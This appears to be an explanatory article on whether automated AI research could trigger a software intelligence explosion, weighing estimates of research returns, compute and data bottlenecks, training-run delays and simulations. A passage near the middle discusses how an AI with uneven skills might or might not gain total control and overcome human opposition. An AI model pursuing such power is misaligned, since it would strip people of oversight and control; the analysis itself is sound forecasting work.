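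The output data are even more limited. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each subfield, so they assumed that the rate had been constant. A single growth rate can't determine both *λ* and *β*, so the estimate of each depends partly on the statistical assumptions. Ho and Whitfill hope that the ratio of the two is more reliable than either exponent alone.

They also tried a different measure of research effort, using OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while algorithmic efficiency tripled. If compute accounts for about two thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimate from OpenAI's budget, then on a logarithmic scale

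*r* ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is just below the threshold. But OpenAI also benefits from academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including academic research would lower the measured growth in effort and raise *r*.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate *r* at about 1 as an intermediate step in their calibration for 2026, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The result is very sensitive to the efficiency figure. Their survey of the evidence also lists an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when later stages of training are included. With effort still tripling, that would make *r* about 2.1.

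Older work on software found similar values. *GATE* reports that Erdil and his co-authors found returns of around 1.25 in areas including computer vision and computer chess. Chess has unusually good data, because anyone can run old and new versions of an engine such as Stockfish against each other and work out how much less compute the new one needs to play equally well. But even when output is this easy to measure, it's unclear whether to count the labour of the few people working on the best engines or of everyone who writes game-playing programs. In a young field the narrower group often grows much faster, so counting only that group makes *r* look lower.

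Erdil and colleagues report a more basic problem. They found that often no available measure of research effort predicts progress better than a model in which effort has no effect (*λ* = 0). This doesn't mean research effort is useless, because historical data are often too noisy to show how much it helps, and certainly too noisy to distinguish an *r* of 0.9 from one of 1.2.

The estimates cluster near or somewhat above 1, so an error of 20 or 30 percent can change the forecast from progress that accelerates to progress that fades.

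### A tenfold faster pace in 17 months

To show how quickly progress could accelerate, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three subfields, which gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01. Because *λ* − *β* is 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last.

The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. The nine doublings then take

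4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The example is conservative in leaving out the initial jump in labour, but it also leaves out every limit on compute and data.

The example's weak point is its pair of exponents. Their ratio *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference *λ* − *β* determines how much each doubling speeds up the next, and pairs with the same ratio can differ widely in *λ* − *β*. Ho and Whitfill regard a *λ* above 1 as unrealistic, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. The next table shows the example with one assumption changed at a time, or with both exponents taken from *GATE*.

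| Case | *r* | Time until progress is ten times faster | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' example | 1.39 | 17 months | about 370-fold |
| Both exponents halved | 1.39 | 32 months | about 130,000-fold |
| *GATE*'s exponents (0.40 and 0.32) | 1.25 | 6 years | about 3 trillion-fold |
| First doubling takes 7.6 months | 1.39 | 29 months | about 370-fold |

The last row uses a threefold improvement in efficiency each year, the rate Ho and Whitfill use for language models, instead of the faster rate that a 4.5-month doubling implies.

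With *GATE*'s exponents, *r* is still above 1, but software would have to become trillions of times more efficient before the pace rose tenfold. Software might reach its physical limits long before that. So even a reliable finding that *r* is above 1 would not show that an intelligence explosion will follow.

At the other extreme, the pace in the example rises tenfold after about 17 months, and the equation reaches infinity at 19 months. But real research needs time for experiments, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists have also tested the equation mostly on growth of a few percent a year, so the 17-month figure is best read as an illustration of how the feedback compounds.

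### What software quality measures

The equation treats *A* as one number, but software can improve in at least two ways. One is better *inference efficiency*, where a system of a given ability takes less compute to run. This fits the model exactly, because halving the compute each AI researcher needs lets the company run twice as many.

Algorithmic efficiency measures *training efficiency*. Improving it lets the company train a more capable system on the same chips, but doesn't automatically give it more copies. To keep *E* proportional to *A*, Chan and colleagues have to assume that doubling training efficiency makes the workforce as productive as doubling its size would. They call this assumption potentially questionable, and it matters a great deal because the existing estimates of *r* for AI use training efficiency.

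One way to relax it is to let labour grow as *A^c*, where *c* measures how well software gains turn into research labour. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies labour by 2^*c*, and progress accelerates only if

*c × r* > 1

*c* must be above about 0.72 if *r* is 1.39, and above 0.83 if *r* is 1.2. If doubling training efficiency were equivalent to only a 40 percent increase in the number of researchers (*c* ≈ 0.5), even an *r* of 1.9 would be slightly too low.

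Nobody has measured *c*, and it could be above or below 1. Chan and colleagues point out that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one brilliant one. Similarly, Ho and Whitfill note that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably change very little. If research depends heavily on the quality of its best minds, making the AI smarter could help more than the model implies, and *c* would be above 1. But intelligence may have risen much more slowly than efficiency, so that several doublings of efficiency bring only a modest gain in ability.

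A company would also improve training and inference at the same time, making its AI researchers both more capable and cheaper to run, and the two gains would reinforce each other. Estimates based on training alone leave out the gain from inference. Most estimates also leave out later stages of training, such as teaching a model to reason through problems or use tools. The true feedback could therefore be stronger than the estimates imply.

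### Progress that depended on growing compute

A software intelligence explosion has to run on a fixed stock of chips. The data used to estimate *r* come from years when the number of chips was growing very fast, and some of the apparent software progress may have required the extra hardware.

For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. If a company kept finding methods like this while its compute tripled every year, its records would show steadily improving software. A statistician comparing those records with the number of researchers would credit the researchers rather than the growing compute. Once the compute stopped growing, a method that helps only at the next larger scale would be useless to the company, and progress would slow even if the same researchers worked just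 as hard.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the efficiency of pretraining, the first stage of training, improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. If research effort tripled each year, those rates would put *r* at about 0.8 and 0.4. The higher figure would probably be closer at first for a company with a fixed stock of chips, because it would still be training at the scale it had already reached.

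The algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also seem to need the most compute to discover and validate, according to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. This is another reason to expect a lower *r* when the supply of chips is fixed. Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction for fixed experimental compute brings all their estimates of *r* below 1. Chan and colleagues hope that automated researchers could partly get around this by running experiments that use less compute or by predicting large-scale results from small ones, as human researchers already do to some extent.

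### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improvement can keep accelerating. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that there is too little support for the growth needed to quickly reach intelligence far beyond the human level. One of his main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find once people have found the easy ones.

The best-known evidence comes from *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. One of its cases is Moore's law, roughly the observation that the capacity of computer chips doubles every two years. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, chip makers kept up this pace from 1971 to 2014 only by putting far more money and labour into research, as research productivity fell eighteenfold. Research on drugs and crops shows the same pattern.

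Thorstad adds that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement, according to *Summary*, an outline of his paper posted on an effective altruism forum. If every cycle made research 5 percent less productive, for example, research would be about one-thirteenth as productive after fifty cycles.

The growth model already includes this decline, in the exponent *β*. In the 17-month example, nine doublings of software quality make research about 545 times less productive, a far worse decline than the one for computer chips. Progress speeds up anyway because the AI workforce grows 512-fold at the same time. With *λ* at 1.40, the extra labour alone would multiply the pace by about 6,200, so the net pace is about 11 times faster. Chip makers had no comparable feedback, because better chips helped engineers design the next ones but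 didn't double the number of engineers.

Moore's law looks favourable to acceleration on this measure. Over those 43 years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew eighteenfold, or about four doublings. That makes *r* about 5. The model implies that progress would have accelerated dramatically if the number of chip researchers had grown in proportion to chip capacity. This figure overstates the returns to labour alone, because Bloom and colleagues counted all research spending, including equipment. Still, *r* can be very high even when research productivity falls eighteenfold, so evidence that ideas get harder to find does not by itself show that an AI feedback loop would fade.

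Bloom and colleagues could also study only industries where they could match research spending to results. They considered the price of artificial light, which has a long historical record, but dropped it because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed and they couldn't count all the relevant research. This is another reason not to apply values of *r* from other industries to AI.

But the growth of labour with *A* only answers Thorstad's objection if the extra labour helps enough. If *λ* in the 17-month example were 0.8, a more ordinary value, the same nine doublings would slow progress to about a quarter of its original pace, despite the 512-fold larger workforce. Thorstad also thinks extraordinary claims about growth need extraordinary evidence, and the available estimates of *r* don't meet that standard.

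The dispute is partly about how much growth the singularity hypothesis involves. *Rebooting the singularity*, which defends the hypothesis against recent philosophical criticism, describes it as a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. Thorstad criticises a stronger claim, that an AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. An *r* slightly above 1, or a large initial jump in labour, might be enough for rapid progress. Reaching the level of intelligence in Thorstad's version would probably take many more doublings, with *r* staying high enough throughout.

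The value of *r* must fall below 1 before software reaches its physical limits, but nobody knows how many doublings will happen first.

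## What could slow or stop the feedback

Even if *r* is above 1, adding AI researchers speeds up progress only while labour is what limits research. Labour is the growth model's only input, but a real AI company also needs chips for experiments, people for whatever the AI can't do, training runs large enough for new methods to improve results, and data. A shortage of any of these could stall the feedback, however many AI researchers the company ran.

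### Compute for experiments

Researchers usually have to test a new training method to find out whether it works, and testing requires chips. If better researchers need fewer experiments because they choose and design them more carefully, then labour and compute are substitutes. If every idea needs a large test no matter who thought of it, they are complements, and adding researchers only lengthens the wait for chips.

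Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replace labour in the growth model with research effort *F*, which combines research compute *K* and labour *L*:

*F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))*

Here *γ* (gamma) is the weight of compute. The table shows how much research effort grows if labour grows and compute doesn't, with labour and compute weighted equally.

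| *σ* | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times the effort | 2.00 times | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 7.5 times | 32 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | no ceiling |
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times | no ceiling |

When *σ* is above 1, compute doesn't change the condition for acceleration, which is still that *r* exceeds 1. When *σ* is exactly 1, *r* has to exceed 1/(1 − *γ*). If compute makes up two thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, *r* has to exceed 3.

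When *σ* is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find, because a fixed human staff could then produce an explosion without any help from AI. The ceiling can still be high. With a *σ* of 0.9, ten thousand times the labour raises research effort 32-fold, which would make progress much faster for a while, though it couldn't keep accelerating.

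To estimate *σ*, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and compute between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Their method relies on prices, because a company that can replace people with compute will buy much more compute per employee when it gets cheaper relative to wages. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, and compute per employee rises by more than 1 percent, *σ* is above 1. They estimated *σ* at 2.58, which makes staff and compute strong substitutes.

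A second version counts how many experiments a company can afford to run near the size of its largest AI model, because useful experiments may have to grow as AI models do. It gave a *σ* of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative *σ*, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A *σ* of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The versions give different results because compute became far cheaper relative to wages, while large experiments became more expensive. As compute got cheaper, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as they would if it could replace people. But the largest models grew even faster than compute got cheaper. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows a hundredfold, that run costs ten times as much. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on large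 experiments, as they would if they couldn't do without them.

Neither estimate is very trustworthy. If the raw-compute version were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, but doing so changed it completely. That version's estimate also falls to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, when compute prices are calculated another way, although Whitfill and Wu describe the result as qualitatively similar.

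The version with large experiments has a worse data problem. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that their estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could settle the question by giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute. It would be simpler to ask managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff, and how much faster with twice the compute.

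The usual reply to the compute objection is that experiments can be small. If tests at a thousandth of full size predict full-size results, researchers can run a thousand of them with the compute for one large experiment. They can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and Chan and colleagues think it plausible that more research would improve the methods. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed skill at extrapolation raises the ceiling only once. For progress to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that ever smaller tests were enough.

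Researchers have also been misled by small tests before. In 2020, researchers published a rule for dividing training compute between a bigger model and more text. Later work traced its errors partly to the small models used to derive it, and a corrected rule, Chinchilla, followed in 2022. The two rules did about equally well at the sizes tested for the original rule. For the large training runs of 2023, however, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the correction improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7.

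### Work that AI can't do

Suppose AI does 90 percent of research work a hundred times faster, and people do the other 10 percent at their old pace. The whole then goes only about nine times faster:

1 / (0.10 + 0.90/100) ≈ 9.2

The parts of AI research that AI can't speed up limit how fast the whole can go. If AI makes 90 percent of the work 100 times faster, the whole goes about 9 times faster. If it speeds up 99 percent of the work by the same factor, the whole goes about 50 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would only raise these figures to 10 and 100.

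This calculation assumes that research needs every kind of work in fixed proportions. In practice a company might partly make up for scarce human judgement by, for example, having its AI run many more checks before each decision. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for this. If *h* is the share of tasks that only people can do, and AI labour for all the others is unlimited, research effort can reach at most

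*h^(−1/(1−σ))*

times what the people would achieve alone, where *σ* is now the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. With *σ* at 0 and *h* at 10 percent, the limit is 10, as before. With *σ* at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, it is about 370.

In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some tasks, but an intelligence explosion can still happen if their share shrinks fast enough that the limit on research effort rises faster than ideas get harder to find. AI researchers must also come to need less computing power, because a company that automates more tasks without improving efficiency is just spreading the same chips over more work. Tadepalli calculates separate returns for automation and efficiency, each comparable to *r*, and progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1.

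The estimate for automation comes from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli assumes that tasks become rarer in a regular way as they get longer. For example, if half as many tasks take over 20 hours as take over 10, a model whose horizon doubles from 10 to 20 hours halves the share of tasks beyond its reach. On this basis, the return is 3.45 for automation (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When Tadepalli drew many random values for the uncertain inputs, an intelligence explosion followed in 49 percent of the draws, and efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent.

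These results suggest that tasks that are hard to automate are a smaller obstacle than the cost of running AI researchers. However, METR's tasks come from software and research work that it can set and score. Deciding which problem to work on is harder to score and may be harder to automate. The model also leaves out compute for experiments and training, so the 49 percent applies only if that compute doesn't limit progress.

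Chan and colleagues say there is no empirical data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they will slow progress, but they report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Some work also has to wait for the results of other work, however many researchers are available. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this could delay singular growth.

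### Chips and money from a growing economy

A fixed stock of chips is a reasonable assumption for a few months, but over several years AI could help design better chips, manufacture more of them and earn the money to pay for both. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two kinds of feedback beyond software. Progress in one field can speed up research in others, and higher economic output can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

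In one simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to singular growth within six years. Tasks that resist automation don't prevent this growth if automation advances fast enough.

Cunningham and colleagues derive that progress accelerates if the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1. For example, a software loop with a strength of 0.8 would fade without other loops, but progress would keep accelerating if loops through the economy added 0.3. The economic loops don't need to involve the whole economy, since a single company can sell access to a better model and spend the revenue on chips.

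Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These odds are judgements, but they pose a problem for predictions of a sudden takeover, because chip production, the loop most likely to keep going, is also slow. Companies have to build factories and data centres, and other countries and companies could see the construction and respond.

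Governments and local residents can also hinder the chip supply. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

### Methods that need large training runs

If AI researchers have a fixed stock of chips, it matters how many algorithmic improvements work without larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer, put back older versions of its components one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well.

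Most of the newer components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the switch to the transformer from an older kind of network, the LSTM, made the small model only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

The missing progress depended largely on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. It was about 8-fold at an easy accuracy target, 29-fold at a harder one, and about 77-fold when they extended the trend to the training runs of 2017. Their reconstruction, extended to 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, which both help more in larger runs, account for 88 percent of that gain. At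 very small scale, the total gain over the decade may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give in the same time.

These figures rest on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, while current models have billions or trillions. A small error in the slope of the trend therefore produces a large error in the estimates for 2023. The study also covers no inventions after 2023, so it leaves out most of the recent work on training models to reason.

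Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured rate of progress depends on which older model researchers use for comparison. Suppose a company trains the same design every year, with more compute each time. If the design always needs half as much compute as an ordinary transformer, its measured progress against that transformer is zero. Measured against an LSTM, the same design improves by about 63 percent a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as the runs get larger. Some of the software progress behind the estimates of *r* could be a similar result of the choice of comparison model.

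Cunningham and colleagues use a toy model to show how badly this could limit an intelligence explosion. Researchers usually assume that capability *C* is algorithmic efficiency times training compute, *C = A × T*. In an extreme alternative,

*C = min(A, T) × T*

so better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*. If *T* is 100 and *A* is 50, both formulas give a capability of 5,000. If AI researchers then raise *A* to a million, the usual formula gives 100 million, but the alternative gives only 10,000, and capability stays there until the company gets more chips. In such a world AI researchers might design a superintelligence without having enough compute to train it.

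Cunningham and colleagues also offer a reply. Companies may have found methods that suit large runs because their growing compute made those methods worth looking for. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers would look for ways to get more out of the runs those chips allowed, as academic groups with small budgets already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. The reply is plausible, but academics already had good reason to look for large gains at small scale, and the gains there have been small. A company with a fixed stock of chips would still be in a better position than those academics, because its runs would be enormous.

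### Data that the AI can check for itself

Language models have learned mostly from text that people wrote. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Human experts may also struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are.

In mathematics and programming, developers can train models without human demonstrations by using problems whose answers a computer can check. Much of AI research works similarly, because an AI can change a training method, run it and see whether the result improved. This helps the feedback, which depends mainly on AI getting better at AI research.

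In fields such as biology, the AI might have to wait for physical experiments. Suppose a system needs a million test results to master a skill, and its owner can run a thousand tests at once. If each test is a program that takes one second, the system has its results in 17 minutes. If each is a laboratory experiment that takes a day, it needs almost three years. A system that learned more from each result would need fewer, and accurate simulations could replace some experiments, but developers would still need real results to check the simulations.

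Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who claims in an essay that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, and Anson Ho and co-authors, who argue in a study that most of it lets models get more out of the data they have. If Millidge is right, some of the gains are hard to repeat, because a company can filter the junk out of its training text only once. But it can keep making new practice problems for its models, and AI could take over much of that work.

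### Growth spurts

Each of these limits could end an acceleration after it had begun. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They consider it likely because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others. In their example, training has two necessary parts whose compute costs add up. If *A₁* and *A₂* are the efficiencies of the parts, overall efficiency *A* follows

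*1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂*

Suppose each of the two parts accounts for half of the compute, and AI can improve only the second. Making that part ten times more efficient cuts total compute to 55 percent of its original level, so overall efficiency rises about 1.8-fold. A hundredfold improvement raises overall efficiency 1.98-fold, and no improvement to the second part can double it. At the start, a 1 percent gain in the second part's efficiency (*A₂*) raises overall efficiency by about half a percent. After the hundredfold improvement, the same gain adds only about a hundredth of a percent.

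A spurt can also end because the part that AI is improving cannot be improved much further. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already reaches half the hardware's maximum speed, AI can at most double the code's speed.

METR saw something similar when it gave AI agents the task of speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress had roughly levelled off by the time they had spent a few thousand dollars. Extra spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, so they are weak evidence of how newer systems would do.

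While a spurt lasts, it may look much like the start of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency rises faster and faster, and a correct estimate of the feedback's strength could be above 1. So forecasters would also need to know how much of the remaining cost lies in parts that AI can't yet improve. If AI learned to improve those parts too, a new spurt could begin after the old one stalled.

### Fast progress in narrow skills

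The feedback can continue even if AI improves only at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Their condition for algorithmic efficiency to keep accelerating involves only the narrow capabilities. Broad capabilities will accelerate as well only if the gains carry over to them strongly enough, and a shortage of data for practical skills could prevent that. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. It would probably extend to other work that computers can check, such as mathematics, games and much of programming.

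An intelligence explosion would be less likely to lead to total control if the AI's skills improved unevenly. A system that had improved enormously at programming might be extremely good at breaking into computers, and that alone would make it dangerous. But overcoming all opposition would also take skill at persuading officials, running supply chains and predicting what an army will do. Feedback on those skills is slow and ambiguous, and nobody can repeat a war many times to see which plan works best. AI research could accelerate enormously without producing a superintelligence, because the resulting system could still be ordinary or worse in fields that matter for power.

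The gap might not last. Cunningham and colleagues note that a narrow system working to raise its benchmark scores could discover how to learn from very few examples, or how to update its own weights while in use. It could then learn politics or logistics from the limited experience available, much as people do. People outside the company might get little warning, because a system that had been mediocre at most practical work would start to catch up in all of it at once.

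## How fast and how far an intelligence explosion could run

The equation behind the 17-month example reaches infinity at 19 months, so it must fail before then. Ord concludes that fewer kinds of feedback would head for infinity than the growth model suggests, mainly because each new AI system takes time to make.

### A test for singular growth

Write the growth of capability *A* as *dA/dt = f(A)*, where *f* can be any function and not just a power of *A*. Since *f(A)* is the speed of the climb at height *A*, a small gain *dA* takes a time of *dA/f(A)*. Adding up these times all the way from the starting level *A₀* gives

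*time to reach infinity = ∫ dA / f(A)*, from *A₀* to ∞

Growth is singular if this integral is finite, provided *f* stays positive as *A* grows. If *f(A) = A²* and *A* starts at 1, the integral equals 1, so *A* becomes infinite after one unit of time. If *f(A) = A*, which gives ordinary exponential growth, the integral is infinite, so *A* never becomes infinite in finite time.

If *f* is a power of *A*, any growth faster than exponential is singular, even with a growth exponent of 1.001. Ord shows that this isn't true of other functions. Take

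*dA/dt = A log A*

Substituting *x* = log *A* turns this into *dx/dt = x*, so log *A* grows exponentially and *A = A₀^(e^t)*. From a start of 10, *A* reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and more than 10^20 after three. It eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at every point in time.

Growth could take this form if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity is proportional to log *A*, because they learn from one another's results. But only a narrow range of functions produces such growth. If *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A* (log *A*)², it becomes infinite in finite time, while even a mild tendency for ideas to get harder to find could slow growth to exponential or less.

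The test depends on *f* at every level up to infinity, which limits what measurements can show. Suppose capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If that pattern continued, *A* would grow roughly as *e^(0.05t²)*, with *t* in months. It would increase about 1,300-fold in the first year but never become infinite, even though the early months look like the start of a singularity. An *r* above 1 measured today is some evidence that growth will accelerate for a while, but it can't show where the acceleration will end.

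Some measures could reach infinity without anything very dramatic happening. If a system stopped making mistakes on one kind of task, the average time between its mistakes would be infinite, but its success rate would only reach 100 percent. METR's time horizon is a similar measure. Ord notes that a system with an infinite horizon on METR's tasks could still be worse than people at learning from few examples or at having original ideas.

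### Why the rounds would have to keep getting shorter

A differential equation models the feedback as continuous, with each improvement immediately helping to produce the next. Real feedback happens in rounds. Ord compares it to a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume climbs in steps too short for most people to notice. In AI development, a step can last months.

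If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total by that date is finite, however large the gains are. With *f(A) = A²*, the continuous equation reaches infinity in finite time, but the same rule applied in rounds of fixed length produces only double-exponential growth, as the continuous equation does with *f(A) = A log A*.

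Growth in rounds is therefore singular only if capability eventually passes every finite level and infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. The second condition means that the generation times *T₁*, *T₂*, *T₃* and so on must have a finite sum. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year and so on meet it, because they add up to 2 years. Yudkowsky used rounds like these to get to infinity in his early hardware argument, a version of which Ray Solomonoff had published in 1985. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on shrink too slowly, so their sum grows without limit.

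The size of the gains hardly affects whether growth is singular, meaning that *A* reaches infinity in a finite time. In one of Ord's examples, round *i* takes 1/*i* units of time and multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. *A* grows extremely fast, but the growth is not singular. In another, the rounds shorten very slightly faster, as 1/*i*^1.01, and round *i* adds only 1/*i* to *A*, yet *A* reaches infinity after about 100 units of time.

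However, that second system would grow very slowly most of the time. After a trillion rounds, it would have gained about 28 units in total, while the first system would have reached astronomically large values within a few rounds. Whether growth is singular is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Few people, if any, thought that capability would really become infinite, so Ord's analysis is more useful for drawing attention to how short the rounds can get.

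He thinks it very unlikely that they can approach zero. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades to develop, and a better way of pretraining takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold (the program that gives it tools and instructions) in seconds, but if the model itself doesn't change, it will probably soon run out of improvements to make.

Ord suggests that an intelligence explosion would start with exponential progress at the speed of human research. As AI took over the work, each round of improvement would take less time, and growth would become faster than exponential. Once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, progress would settle into a new, much steeper exponential, provided each round still improved capability by the same proportion. Progress would finally level off near some ceiling.

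Ord can't estimate how fast an intelligence explosion would run, because he has no measurements of how long each round of improvement takes now. He proposes that governments consider requiring leading AI companies to report these times, separately for pretraining and for later stages of training.

### Three-month training runs

In the 17-month example, the successive doublings of software quality take 4.5 months, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and so on, each 76 percent as long as the one before. All of them together, to infinity, take

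4.5 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 19 months

If the company needs three months to train a new model, the third doubling would already take less time than a training run. The ninth would take about two weeks.

A doubling can take less time than a training run, since one training run could bring several doublings. But the equation assumes that the company's AI researchers improve as soon as someone finds a better algorithm. If the algorithm only helps once a new model has been trained with it, the company has to keep using its old AI researchers until then.

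We can calculate the effect by keeping the example's exponents and starting pace but letting the AI workforce improve only once every three months, when a new model is ready.

| Months from the start | Software improvement, continuous feedback | Software improvement, three-month rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.7-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 12 | 13-fold | 5-fold |
| 18 | 1,900-fold | 18-fold |
| 24 | (infinite since month 19) | about 110-fold |
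| 30 | | 1,900-fold |

The training runs delay a 1,900-fold improvement by a year, but progress still accelerates because the gain per round grows from about 40 percent in the first round to fivefold in the tenth. From this starting point, a fixed three-month wait rules out a takeoff in days or weeks but still allows one in two or three years.

The company could also shorten its training runs. If an improvement halves the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, the company can use it to train either a better model in the same three months or an equally good one in six weeks, but not both. In the example, the pace of progress doubles after every 2.6 doublings of software. If training has to become twice as fast each time the pace doubles, one more doubling of software goes into shortening the runs, so the pace doubles only after every 3.6 doublings. Each software doubling then takes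 82 percent as long as the last, and the whole series takes about 25 months instead of 19.

That is a modest delay, but it depends on training runs continuing to get shorter. Once the pace had risen a hundredfold, a three-month run would have to finish in less than a day. Ord expects training time to stop falling well before it gets near zero.

A company can also save time by applying a new method of post-training, the later stages in which a model practises tasks, to a model it already has. This avoids repeating the pretraining, so each round of improvement could take weeks or perhaps days. But the gains from repeatedly improving the same pretrained model may diminish quickly. A company would probably run many short rounds of post-training between occasional long rounds of pretraining. Once the short rounds stopped yielding much improvement, the length of the pretraining rounds would limit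 the speed of progress.

### A simulation with a ceiling

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden try to estimate the whole course of a software intelligence explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which Forethought published in August 2025. Their simulation begins when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast as a person. It assumes that the stock of chips stays fixed from then on and that nobody pauses to check that the new systems are safe.

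They draw values for four uncertain quantities many thousands of times over, or enough times to get stable percentages, and see what happens in each draw:

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| *r*, adjusted for fixed compute | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
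| Doublings of pace from an instant doubling of labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The adjusted *r* is the ordinary *r* multiplied by labour's share of research effort, which Davidson and Houlden put at one half. Progress still accelerates when the adjusted *r* is above 1. This adjustment assumes an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of exactly 1, so it ignores the possibility that scarce compute puts a hard cap on research effort.

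The last quantity in the table, which measures the returns to parallel labour, is *λ* multiplied by the same one half. With the middle value, doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up progress by a factor of only 2^0.3, or 1.23.

Davidson and Houlden assume that *r* falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. Progress therefore starts to slow long before the limit, when *r* drops below 1. If *r* starts at 1.2, this happens after only a sixth of the doublings.

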